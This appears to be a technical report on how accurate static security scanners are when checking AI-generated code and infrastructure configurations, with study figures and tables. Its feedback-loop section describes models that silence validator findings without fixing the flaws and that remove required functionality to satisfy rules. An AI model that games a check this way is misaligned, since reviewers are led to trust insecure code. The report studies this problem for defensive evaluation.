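Firouzi and Ghafari tested CodeQL and Semgrep, and treated human reviewers' judgments as correct. GPT-4o wrote the 1,080 programs, ten for each of 108 Python tasks, using a prompting technique in which the model criticises and improves its own code. Each task targets one weakness from the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous types. One reviewer examined every program and another examined one program per task. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.94, far above the 0.36 between the two engineers in the study by Lunghi and colleagues. The question was probably easier, since the reviewers only had to decide whether one specified weakness was present.

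The reviewers judged 61 percent of the programs secure. Semgrep passed 60 percent and CodeQL 80 percent. On these totals alone, Semgrep looks almost perfect and CodeQL looks much too lenient.

The verdicts on individual programs tell a different story. The paper's precision and recall figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure and flagged | 227 | 143 |
| Secure but flagged | 210 | 71 |
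| Insecure but passed | 194 | 278 |
| Secure and passed | 449 | 588 |

Semgrep raised about 210 false alarms and missed about 194 insecure programs. These errors nearly cancel out, so the share of programs it flagged is within a percentage point of the share that were actually insecure, even though it misjudged more than 400 programs. CodeQL misjudged fewer programs, but the share it flagged is far too low because it missed many more insecure programs than it wrongly flagged secure ones.

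The paper reports that 65 percent of Semgrep's verdicts and 61 percent of CodeQL's were correct. However, its precision and recall figures imply about 63 percent for Semgrep and 68 percent for CodeQL, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. This matters when choosing between the two tools, because it reverses their order, but it matters less for the general conclusion. Neither tool did much better on this measure than a program that passed everything, which would have been right 61 percent of the time.

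In the same study, a gate that blocked whatever either tool flagged would have had a recall of about 58 percent, compared with 54 percent for Semgrep alone. CodeQL added little because it flagged only 34 percent of the insecure programs, and Semgrep also flagged most of those, so the two tools overlapped on 30 percent of the insecure programs. If the tools' errors had been independent, the combined recall would have been about 70 percent.

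The labels cover only the weakness each task targeted, but the tools often reported other types of weakness, so some apparent false alarms may be correct warnings about a different flaw.

### Counting findings in agent-built apps

The tasks so far involved writing a function, a file or a small server. Theori, a security company, looked at complete applications. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 new apps, some from a careful specification and some from a casual request such as "make me a simple board". An AI system also rewrote an existing PHP bulletin board, Gnuboard, to make it more secure. Theori scanned all 28 with Xint, its commercial testing platform. Xint is not a rule-based validator, so we can't infer from its results how accurate Semgrep or CodeQL are. The study is useful mainly for the kinds of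 flaw it found.

The scans produced 8,827 raw detections. After Xint merged the duplicates, 513 distinct findings remained, and Theori kept 434 of them.

The closest thing to a precision for Xint is 434 out of 513, or 85 percent, though this counts findings where the studies above count programs. Dividing 434 by all 8,827 detections gives only 5 percent, which understates how often Xint was correct because most of the other detections were repeated reports of the same flaws. Recall is unknown because nobody looked for the flaws that Xint missed.

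It is also unclear how Theori decided which findings to keep. The method section says that Theori proved the 434 findings exploitable with proof-of-concept attacks. The list of caveats says they are "real and verified but are not exploit-proven" because the verdicts rest on evidence in the code, without live exploits. It also says that the team removed about 4 percent of the initial findings, but the drop from 513 to 434 is 15 percent. Press reports repeated the stronger claim, and SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* presents all 434 as exploitable. The caveats are more specific and less flattering to the product, so it is safer to treat the findings as flaws that Theori considers real after checking the source code.

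The most common type was resource exhaustion, with 93 findings. A typical case is a page that lets a visitor request a million records at once, or a login form without a limit on attempts. Authorization flaws came next with 88. However, 238 of the 434 findings come from the rewritten bulletin board alone, and it differed a great deal from the new apps:

| | 27 new apps | Rewritten bulletin board |
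|---|---|---|
| All findings | 196 | 238 |
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Authorization | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Injection of all kinds | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |

Xint reports that injection "barely showed up", which is true of the new apps. The models usually chose parameterised queries without being asked, so the flaw in the invoice function would have been rare there. Injection was common in the bulletin board, but one application isn't enough to tell whether its size, its age or the rewriting was responsible.

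Xint rated 23 findings in the new apps critical, and 11 of these concerned exposed secrets, such as a default signing key that an attacker can use to forge a login.

### Why the results differ

The base rate ranged from 39 to 76 percent in these studies, so recall and the false positive rate allow a fairer comparison than precision.

| Study and validator | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
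|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, CodeQL and Joern | 60% | 27% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep | 54% | 32% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | 32% | 36% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | 94% | 86% |

The rows for Lunghi and colleagues are again for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with Semgrep and Bandit combined.

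CodeQL has the best results in this table. It flagged insecure programs about three times as often as secure ones, while Semgrep's ratio on the same 1,080 programs was less than two. That fits how the tools work, since CodeQL checks whether untrusted data reaches the dangerous operation. But CodeQL's advantage here is in precision, and it still missed two thirds of the insecure programs.

Part of the variation comes from how closely the rules fit the tasks. Yu and colleagues ran only the queries for the weakness being tested, an advantage that an ordinary gate doesn't have. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* goes further and includes CodeQL queries for the benchmark's specific scenarios. In its manual check of 40 outputs, CodeQL classified 37 correctly, with 95 percent precision and 90.5 percent recall.

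These are by far the best figures for any validator discussed here, but the recall needs a correction because the sample was balanced between flagged and passed outputs. The published figures correspond to 19 insecure outputs among 20 flagged ones and 2 among 20 that passed. If CodeQL passed 80 percent of all outputs and the same shares held, each miss would count four times as much as each detection, and recall would be about 70 percent. That is still good, and it suggests that a team that knows its model's usual mistakes can gain a lot by writing rules for them.

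The oracles also differ, especially in which code they leave untested. Of the 1,355 Python files that Pourleyli and colleagues studied, 654 passed both Bandit and Semgrep, and the team found full or partial evidence of an exploit for 95 of those, or 14.5 percent. They attacked only the 235 files in which their language model had suspected a weakness, and the other 419 count as not exploited although nobody tried to exploit them. The 14.5 percent is far below the 63 percent that Yu and colleagues found, but it includes only flaws that this process could demonstrate, and the true share may well be higher.

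Results also varied with the source of the files. The exploits confirmed 34 percent of the suspected weaknesses in RedCode, a collection of risky programs for testing coding agents, but only 5 percent of those in SecurityEval, a set of security exercises. Any single figure for "passed but exploitable" depends heavily on the mix of code tested.

### Which weaknesses rules catch

Rules work best when a single call is enough to raise suspicion. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, the most common findings were about `eval` (which runs text as code), `pickle` (which can run code while loading data), operating system commands run through a shell, and Python's standard XML parser. Semgrep and Bandit both have rules for all of these. But only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted the model during the experiments that gave it feedback.

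Validators miss some weaknesses because they have no rule for them. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) aimed to test for the CWE Top 25, but CodeQL covers only some of these types, so the study also used GPT-4o to search the code. Pourleyli and colleagues often confirmed weak random number generators (CWE-338) and password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916), but neither Bandit nor Semgrep flagged these weaknesses. Such gaps are comparatively easy to close because a rule can list the unsuitable functions. As with MD5, however, the rule will also raise false alarms wherever the function serves a harmless purpose.

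A faulty safeguard is harder to detect. Besides the off-by-one bounds checks, Firouzi and Ghafari describe a web page that should redirect visitors only to addresses at example.com. GPT-4o wrote a regular expression to check the address, but `https://example.com@evil.com` can get past it. A browser treats the `example.com` before the @ as a user name and opens evil.com. Neither tool reported a problem, and the model often presented this code as secure. It fixed the flaw once the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects and the tricks attackers use to disguise an address.

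The hardest cases are missing safeguards that only the project's own policy requires. Models do poorly on these too. When Yu and colleagues showed models only the file to be completed, the models produced working and secure code in 16 percent of attempts at memory safety tasks, but in 2 percent of attempts at access control tasks. Theori saw a similar pattern as applications grew. The models' code usually stopped one user from editing another's post in the small apps, but in the large one it let someone who managed one board edit another person's board.

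Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, offers an explanation in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. Well-documented flaws are also simple, so a model can recognise and fix them with little context. But preventing resource exhaustion requires knowing how many requests the service should handle, and that number is often not in the code.

If Wesie is right, better models will first stop making the mistakes that rules detect. Most of their remaining flaws would then be ones that rules miss, so a validator's recall would fall even if its rules stayed the same. The evidence so far is mixed. On BaxBench, Semgrep and Bandit flagged 42 percent of the exploitable applications from Qwen2.5-72B but only 32 percent of those from the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On RiskyPy, recall was higher for DeepSeek (94 percent) than for Qwen (81 percent). A team that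 switches models should therefore measure recall again.

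## How reliable are the scanners that check configurations?

The best evidence about code scanners comes from working exploits, but studies of configuration scanners mostly use a weaker test. Researchers plant a known fault in a file, or label the misconfigurations in real files by hand, and then count how many a scanner reports. This measures how well scanners find departures from recommended settings, but not how many of those departures an attacker could exploit.

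### Planted faults in Kubernetes files

Kubernetes runs applications from text files called manifests. Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, tested ten freely available scanners on manifests with known faults. They took 67 recommendations from published security guidelines and added 12 from their own experience. For each of the 79, they wrote a manifest with secure settings and then made one setting less secure. If there were several ways to break a recommendation, they wrote a manifest for each, which gave 241 in total. For the invoice application, such a manifest might look like this:

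```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: invoices
spec:
  containers:
    - name: web
      image: example/invoices:1.4
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        readOnlyRootFilesystem: false   # the planted fault
```

The faulty setting lets an intruder who gets into the container overwrite its program files. A scanner counted as detecting the fault only if an alert pointed to that setting.

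Coverage is the share of the 79 recommendations for which a scanner caught at least one faulty version. This is a generous kind of recall, since a scanner that recognises one version of a fault and misses three others gets full credit. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is high only if both are high. A scanner with 100 percent precision and 10 percent recall has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.55. These are the results for the five scanners with the highest coverage:

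| Scanner | Kubernetes rules | Recommendations covered (of 79) | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 | 54.4% | 0.705 |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 | 53.2% | 0.694 |
| Polaris | 44 | 41 | 51.9% | 0.589 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 34 | 43.0% | 0.481 |
| Checkov | 113 | 30 | 38.0% | 0.550 |

Even the best scanner missed almost half of the recommendations. The number of rules a scanner has is a poor guide to its coverage, since Kubescape has six times as many rules as Polaris but found less.

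The published figures imply a precision of nearly 100 percent for KICS, Trivy and Checkov, so their F1 scores differ only because their coverage differs. They may still raise false alarms in practice, because every manifest in the test contained a fault, so the test couldn't measure how often a scanner flags a manifest without one. Kubescape covered more than Checkov but has a lower F1 because only about 55 percent of its results were in the right place. A team that cares more about missed faults than false alarms might still prefer Kubescape, since F1 gives both errors equal weight.

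Scanners did best on settings that a rule can check from a single attribute. Trivy found 25 of the 33 faults in the security settings of pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. Faults in access rights were harder to find, because a program may need a broad permission. KICS found the most of these, 12 of 26. No scanner found more than two of the five faults in network policies.

All ten scanners failed to report namespaces without pod-security labels. A namespace is a named section of a cluster, and these labels determine which pods the cluster rejects there as too privileged. Without them, the cluster usually accepts such pods.

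Using several scanners would have caught many more faults. Nine of the ten rate the severity of their findings, and together those nine rated 61 of the 79 faults, compared with the 43 that KICS found by itself. But a gate that blocks by severity would have to reconcile very different ratings. Kubesec rated the writable file system in the example "info", while kube-score rated it "critical". For 20 faults, the highest and lowest ratings were at least five points apart on a scale from 0 to 10.

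The benchmark can't reveal faults that nobody has written down, because its recommendations come from existing guidelines and practice. It also tests one fault at a time, so it doesn't cover settings that are dangerous only in combination.

### Labelled faults in GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions is a service that builds, tests and releases software automatically. It follows a YAML file called a workflow, which often has access to a project's passwords and permission to change its code. Most workflows also reuse steps, called actions, from other projects. A line such as `uses: acme/check-size@v1` runs whatever code the other project currently publishes under the label `v1`. In March 2025, attackers altered a popular action called tj-actions/changed-files, and workflows that referred to it by label ran the malicious version. Pinning, which means naming an exact version by its commit hash, prevents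 this.

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners on workflows from large technology companies. To measure the scanners' accuracy, two members of the research team separately labelled 54 workflows, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 448 weaknesses, of which 330 were unpinned dependencies.

Two of the scanners, poutine and zizmor, share seven types of weakness, including excessive permissions, injection and exposed secrets. The third in this table, frizbee, checks only for unpinned dependencies:

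| Scanner | Weaknesses counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| poutine | 71 of the seven shared types | 57% | 11% |
| zizmor | 71 of the seven shared types | 23% | 59% |
| frizbee | 330 unpinned dependencies | 100% | 73% |
| zizmor | 330 unpinned dependencies | 100% | 14% |

The first two rows show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The rates imply that poutine found about 8 of the 71 weaknesses and raised 6 false alarms, while zizmor found about 42 and raised 141. A team that switched from poutine to zizmor would find about 34 more weaknesses but get about 135 more false alarms, or about four for each extra weakness found. Zizmor is the better choice if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm and people keep reading its findings.

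Frizbee seems to avoid the trade-off because it has an easier task. A rule can tell from the text alone whether a reference contains a commit hash, without knowing what the workflow is for. Frizbee's misses come largely from a deliberate exception for references to a project's `main` or `master` branch, which is odd for a security gate because those branches can change with every commit.

The trade-off isn't the same for every design, either. A third general scanner, scorecard, covers three of the types that poutine and zizmor share. On those types it had 61 percent precision and 60 percent recall, compared with poutine's 40 and 4 percent. The rates imply that poutine raised fewer false alarms, about 3 compared with about 20 for scorecard, but found only about 2 of the 52 confirmed weaknesses of these types, while scorecard found about 31.

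Fares and colleagues recommend running at least poutine and actionlint, and blocking the change if either reports anything. This is weak protection, judging by their own results. Poutine missed about eight of every nine weaknesses in the seven shared types, and actionlint found 25 percent of the weaknesses in the types it covers. Actionlint is mainly useful for finding workflows that GitHub can't run as intended.

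The accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers compared the number of findings with the number of confirmed weaknesses in each workflow, so a false alarm and a missed weakness of the same type could cancel out. Some types were also rare, with only three weaknesses involving privileged triggers and four involving exposed secrets.

### Why Trivy passes files that Checkov fails

Whether a file passes can depend more on which scanner checks it than on what the file contains. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform files for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. The prompts included no security instructions, general ones or detailed ones. They then ran Checkov and Trivy on every file that passed `terraform validate`.

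With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy in 92.5 percent of cases and Checkov in 23.1 percent. Both figures describe the same 134 files:

| | Passed Trivy | Failed Trivy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed Checkov | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Failed Checkov | 93 | 10 | 103 |
| Total | 124 | 10 | 134 |

Much of the gap comes from the definition of a pass. A file passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above, even if it had low-severity ones, but it passed Checkov only if it failed no checks. Without a paid subscription, Checkov gives no severity ratings, so its users can't apply the same cut-off (Shaw, 2026, *Compared to What?*).

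The rest comes from what the rules require. Across all the models, these were the most common Checkov failures:

| Checkov rule | What it requires | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| CKV2_AWS_62 | A storage bucket sends a notification when its contents change | 583 |
| CKV_AWS_144 | AWS copies the bucket to a second region | 534 |
| CKV2_AWS_11 | A network keeps a record of its connections | 229 |

Notifications and connection records help a team notice or investigate an attack, and a copy in another region helps it recover from an outage, but none of these settings prevents unauthorized access. Checkov fails a private, encrypted bucket of invoices that has no copy in another region, even if the law requires the company to keep its data in one region.

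A Checkov pass means that the file satisfies every rule that applies to it, including rules about monitoring and recovery. A Trivy pass means that the file breaks no rule rated medium or higher. Vargas and colleagues suggest that files which pass only Trivy may be acceptable outside production. The specific rule that failed is a better basis for that decision, since a missing second copy may be harmless even in production, while a public bucket containing real invoices is dangerous even in a test account.

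The detailed prompt listed the scanners' rule identifiers and the settings each rule requires, so a pass partly reflects how well Claude followed a list. Neither figure shows how securely Claude writes Terraform by default. Without security instructions, it passed Trivy in only 4 cases and Checkov in none.

Adding protections to a file can make a scanner report more problems. GPT-5.4's files passed Trivy 51 times with the general security prompt but only 24 times with the detailed one. The researchers attribute the decline to additional resources, such as encrypted logs, whose links to other resources Trivy couldn't resolve. A file without logs would have avoided that problem.

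### Are generated configurations worse than human ones?

A count of findings is hard to interpret without a baseline. Shaw ran Checkov, Trivy and KICS on 1,196 files that models generated for 100 tasks, and on 634 templates written by people. The 12 model configurations included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini as well as small open models.

Shaw divided the number of findings by the number of resources in each file, since files with more resources have more for a scanner to check. This didn't fully correct for file size, because human templates with one resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with 20 or more had 1.10. He therefore compared only files of similar size, and found that generated files had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as human ones, depending on the model. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with 20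 or more, where the difference was not statistically significant.

These results don't establish that models are three or four times as careless as engineers. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins, so a model that produced it was following instructions. Without those prompts, the models still had about 2.4 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. But only 15 prompts left security unspecified, and these are the ones that would show what a model does by default. For prompts of this kind, the ratio was 4.0 in Shaw's classification and 2.5 in a separate one by Chauhan, who had audited the study.

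The human templates weren't written for the same tasks either, and many are curated examples, which may be tidier or more minimal than what companies deploy.

Another problem is that Shaw's program undercounted resources, as he acknowledges. It found an average of 0.9 in the generated CloudFormation files and 1.15 in the Kubernetes files. Undercounting inflates the number of findings per resource and groups large files with small ones. These two formats made up 240 of the 1,196 generated files, so counting errors may explain part of the gap, especially for files counted as having one resource. Comparing only Terraform files of similar size would be more convincing.

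Shaw warns that findings "indicate policy deviations, not proven exploitability", and that a file with no findings is only one that three sets of rules didn't flag. The small model Phi-3, for example, had the fewest findings because its files contained hardly any resources.

Experts might not agree on which deviations matter. When three cloud security practitioners rated a sample of Shaw's tasks for relevance as security tests, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.06).

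### A protection that is present but doesn't work

Most configuration rules check whether a protective setting is present. They don't establish that it protects anything, and the two can differ even when every line looks right. Suppose the invoice project publishes a new version automatically, but only when its release account has changed the main branch:

```yaml
jobs:
  publish:
    if: >
      ${{ github.ref == 'refs/heads/main' &&
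      github.actor == 'invoice-release' }}
```

The condition is correct, but the `>` sign turns the result into text. GitHub treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "false", so the job always runs. A rule that required a condition on every publishing job would pass this file, and most reviewers would too. Fares and colleagues found the same mistake in a well-known open-source project.

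In the full collection of 2,722 workflows, actionlint reported 79 flawed conditions, poutine reported 6, and zizmor reported none, although zizmor's documentation covers this type of flaw. None of the 54 hand-labelled workflows contained such a flaw, so the accuracy of these findings is unknown.

All ten Kubernetes scanners overlooked the pod-security labels, and a rule for those labels would raise the same difficulty. The level `privileged` allows everything, so a rule that checks only whether the label exists would pass a namespace labeled `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: privileged`. A better rule would also check the value, but the file still wouldn't show whether someone had exempted certain users in the cluster's settings.

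The same distinction applies to dangerous settings. A workflow with the trigger `pull_request_target` starts when a stranger proposes a change, and it runs with the project's permissions. This is harmless if the workflow only adds a label to the proposal, but if it runs the stranger's code, the stranger can steal the project's passwords. The zizmor scanner reports the trigger itself, whereas poutine reports it only in combination with a risky step. They produced almost the same number of findings, 196 and 201, even though they apply different rules.

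Semgrep's rule is even narrower because it flags a workflow only if the workflow fetches the stranger's code. Since the rule covers only one way of doing harm, it raised no false alarms in the labelled sample (100 percent precision) but found only one of the three confirmed cases.

A team can find out whether a protection works by analysing what the settings do together, as Zelkova does for access policies, or by trying to get past the protection. The team could test the namespace by submitting a pod with excessive privileges to a test cluster and seeing whether the cluster rejects it. It could test the workflow by proposing a change from an outside account and checking that nothing is published. These tests take more work than a scan, but a few can cover the protections the application depends on most.

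### Language models as configuration checkers

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can consider what a file seems to be for. In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, Bin Bari (2026) tested whether this makes models better at finding misconfigurations. He gave 56 collections of Terraform files to three rule-based scanners and four language models, which had to identify eight types of problem, such as public storage, missing encryption and passwords in the code.

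Each model worked once from instructions alone and once with similar, already labelled examples from a database. These are the results for the scanners and three of the models, with counts calculated from the published rates:

| Checker | Correct findings | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tfsec | 79 | 81 | 49% | 93% |
| Checkov | 75 | 119 | 39% | 88% |
| Terrascan | 45 | 75 | 38% | 52% |
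| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructions only | 78 | 121 | 39% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | 82 | 120 | 41% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1, instructions only | 44 | 93 | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, with examples | 74 | 162 | 31% | 86% |
| o4-mini, instructions only | 65 | 96 | 40% | 76% |
| o4-mini, with examples | 53 | 73 | 42% | 62% |

When given examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found three more misconfigurations than tfsec but raised 39 more false alarms. A difference of three is too small to establish that Claude detects more. The total number of misconfigurations calculated from the recall figures also differs slightly, at 85 for tfsec and 87 for Claude, although both examined the same files.

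The labels also favour tfsec because they came from a tfsec scan that human reviewers then verified. If a model found a real problem that tfsec had missed and the reviewers hadn't added, that finding would count as a false alarm. The comparison with Checkov and Terrascan is fairer, and there Claude had higher recall and slightly higher precision than either.

Claude found more passwords in the code, more overly broad rules for outgoing traffic and more test settings in production files than tfsec did. Recognising a test setting can depend on understanding a name, such as an identifier that contains the word "test". tfsec found more public storage and more excessive permissions, which often result from exact values in several linked settings. The two did equally well at finding missing encryption, open incoming ports and disabled logging.

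This division suggests using rules to block a change when the problem depends on an exact setting, and using a model to add warnings about names, passwords and context for a person to check. Claude's verdicts in this test included about three false alarms for every two correct findings, which made them too unreliable to block changes without review.

Models are also less predictable than tfsec, which produces the same findings for the same file until someone changes the rules or the settings. The same kind of examples raised GPT-5.1's recall from 51 to 86 percent but lowered o4-mini's from 76 to 62 percent. A team that uses a model as a checker should therefore retest it whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the examples.

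## What happens when a model revises its output until the validator is silent?

A gate can send a flagged output back to the model instead of blocking it. The model revises the output, the validator checks it again, and this continues until there are no findings or the attempts run out:

```
output = model(task)
repeat up to 5 times:
    findings = validator(output)
    if there are no findings:
        accept the output
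    output = model(task, output, findings)
block the output
```

Suppose Bandit flags the invoice function. The model can fix it by passing the name separately from the SQL, but it can also write the version with `+=`, which Bandit misses even though a visitor can still inject SQL. It could also delete the search, which removes both the vulnerability and the feature. The loop accepts all three versions because it stops as soon as Bandit reports no findings.

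The version with `+=` silences the finding, meaning that the finding disappears although the output is still insecure. This can happen without the model intending it, because the finding points to a pattern on a particular line and rewriting that line is an obvious response.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before revision, the number of validator findings carries some information about how secure a program is. Once the model has revised its output until the validator reports nothing, every accepted program has zero findings, so the number can no longer separate the secure programs from the rest.

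The loop can also let more insecure files through than a gate that blocks flagged files. In the first invented example, a blocking gate would stop 8 of the 20 insecure files and let 12 through. Suppose the model instead revises all 16 flagged files until they pass. It repairs 4 of the 8 insecure ones, and in the other 4 it removes the findings without fixing the flaws. The pass rate rises from 84 to 100 percent, and the number of insecure files falls from 20 to 16, but all 16 now pass.

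### Guiding a model with Semgrep and Bandit

To find out how much a loop really improves security, one has to score the revised programs with something other than the validator that guided them. Lunghi and colleagues did this for six strategies:

| Strategy | How the model learns of a problem |
|---|---|
| Steering | Semgrep interrupts the model while it writes. The flagged line and everything after it are gone when the model resumes, and the prompt now contains the warning and a recommended fix. |
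| Comment | Semgrep interrupts the model in the same way, but the warning appears as a comment in the code, at the start of the current block. |
| FDSP | The model finishes the program, explains Bandit's report, proposes several fixes and tries each one. |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | The same, with Semgrep's report. |
| PromSec | The model never sees a report. A neural network alters a diagram of the code to reduce Bandit's findings, and the model rewrites the code to match. |
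| Self-Refine | The model criticises its own program without a validator. |

The researchers ran each strategy for at most five rounds with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy. They compared the results with programs that the same models wrote without guidance.

Guidance should help most on RiskyPy, since validators flag so many of the solutions to its 73 tasks. The next table shows how four of the strategies changed two shares of the programs written for RiskyPy, in percentage points. "Unflagged" is the share of programs that work and have no finding from either validator. "Secure" is the share that work and are secure according to the benchmark's language-model judge. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in the "Secure" share.

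| Strategy | DeepSeek: unflagged | DeepSeek: secure | Qwen 72B: unflagged | Qwen 72B: secure | Qwen 14B: unflagged | Qwen 14B: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP | +43.8 | +13.7* | +27.9 | −4.1 | +27.4 | −4.1 |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 | +28.8 | −4.1 |
| Comment | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 | +24.7 | 0.0 |
| Steering | +47.0 | +11.9* | +25.1 | −4.1 | +21.9 | −2.7 |

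All 12 increases in the unflagged share are statistically significant, but the judge confirmed a significant gain in security for only two of them, both with DeepSeek. A study that had scored the programs with Semgrep and Bandit would have reported all 12 as successes. This count excludes PromSec, which also relies on a validator but lowered the unflagged share for all three models.

The judge agreed only moderately with the two engineers who checked it, so it may have failed to confirm some real gains. Silenced findings also account for only part of the gap, because many of the findings that disappeared were false alarms. DeepSeek wrote 219 programs without guidance (three for each of 73 tasks), and 99 of them were working and secure but flagged. Clearing the flags on those 99 would raise the unflagged share by 45 percentage points without making any program safer.

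Other findings disappeared, but the programs also stopped working. Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that the judge considered secure from 54.3 to 77.6 percent, but the share that worked fell from 96.3 to 82.2 percent. FDSP with Semgrep reduced the flagged share of Qwen 14B's programs from 74.0 to 1.4 percent, but 52 percent of all its programs were then unflagged and broken.

Self-Refine gives another reason to be careful about crediting the validator. Without one, it raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs on RiskyPy from 52.5 to 63.5 percent, almost as far as Steering (64.4) and FDSP (66.2). Steering used 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, far fewer than FDSP (9.8 times) or Self-Refine (18.3 times). But it took 9.6 times as long as unguided generation because Semgrep ran after every line, though unguided generation took only two seconds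 per program.

Steering's recommended fixes may also explain some of its success. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote one for each Semgrep rule before the experiment. Comment passed on only Semgrep's own message, and with DeepSeek it lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure. The two strategies differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test, but the comparison suggests that a model benefits from being told how to fix a flaw as well as where the validator found it.

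### What became of the findings

For Steering, Lunghi and colleagues followed each rule that had interrupted a program and compared the final version with the one the model had written without guidance. These are the outcomes on all three benchmarks together:

| Outcome | DeepSeek (354 cases) | Qwen 72B (320) | Qwen 14B (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved: finding gone, program works and is secure | 64 (18%) | 15 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
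| Silenced: finding gone, program works but is insecure | 28 (8%) | 20 (6%) | 9 (8%) |
| Broke: program worked before and no longer does | 32 (9%) | 51 (16%) | 24 (23%) |
| Did nothing: finding still there, or program was already secure | 220 (62%) | 204 (64%) | 60 (57%) |
| Already broken: program didn't work without guidance either | 10 (3%) | 30 (9%) | 12 (11%) |

The rate of silenced findings is only 6 to 8 percent, but a team that runs such a loop mostly sees the cases where the finding went away and the program still works. Among those cases, when the program was insecure to begin with, 28 of 92 were silenced with DeepSeek (30 percent), 20 of 35 with Qwen 72B (57 percent) and 9 of 10 with Qwen 14B. These shares are upper limits because a case still counts as silenced if the model repaired the flagged flaw but the program had a second, unrelated one.

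Whether guidance helped depended largely on how much code the repair touched. Python's standard XML parser can be attacked with a specially prepared file, and the usual repair changes a single line:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET     # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET    # not flagged
```

DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2, while Qwen 72B solved 9 of 99 and broke 6. This was the only rule under which more than one model solved more cases than it broke.

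Replacing `eval` is harder. A calculator that passes the user's formula to `eval` needs another way to compute the answer once that call is removed. DeepSeek managed this in 21 of 33 cases without breaking a program. Qwen 72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. For commands that run through a shell, all three models broke more programs than they solved. A rule's severity did not predict how hard the fix was, since the XML rule and the shell rule both have Semgrep's highest grade.

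### When the finding contradicts the task

Every correct BaxBench application breaks the Semgrep rule against listening on 0.0.0.0, because the task requires that address. Under Steering's prompt, the models were to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. But they removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had fired and the unguided application worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

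With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that an exploit could break into from 32.1 to 22.2 percent. But the share of working applications also fell, from 65.9 to 48.0 percent, and the share both working and secure fell from 38.9 to 28.6 percent. Exploits fail against a server that nobody can reach, so breaking applications can lower the exploit rate. FDSP with Bandit left only 2.4 percent of DeepSeek's applications working and none of Qwen's.

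The table of outcomes understates this damage. It counts only 38 of the BaxBench cases for this rule as broken, because a program that was secure without guidance is classed as "did nothing" even if the guided version no longer works. DeepSeek alone ended up with about 45 fewer working applications than before.

Models don't always remove the behaviour that a validator flags. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses computed at run time, which many RiskyPy tasks call for. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53 percent of those cases. But instructing the model to put the task first was clearly not reliable, so the researchers recommend filtering out findings that conflict with the specification before the model sees them. They also suggest letting a model either fix a finding or justify the flagged code from the specification. Someone would then have to check the justifications,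 since a model could use an unsound one to dismiss a valid finding.

In SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit flagged so few of the insecure programs that the loop seldom had any findings to return to the model, and no strategy produced a significant gain in security.

### Repairing configurations with Checkov's feedback

Results for configurations look much better at first. Chauhan collected 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each of which breaks a different Checkov rule. A repair counts as a "verified fix" if it passes three gates:

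- Checkov can parse the repaired file.
- The finding that prompted the repair is gone.
- The file has no findings under rules that the original satisfied.

Three models attempted the repairs in three ways. The plain prompt asked them to fix the security problem without naming it. The structured prompt named the rule and the affected resource and asked for the answer in JSON, a data format. The loop began with the structured prompt and, if the repair failed a gate, returned the failed attempt with Checkov's output, at most twice. These are the shares of verified fixes for the 50 Terraform files:

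| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
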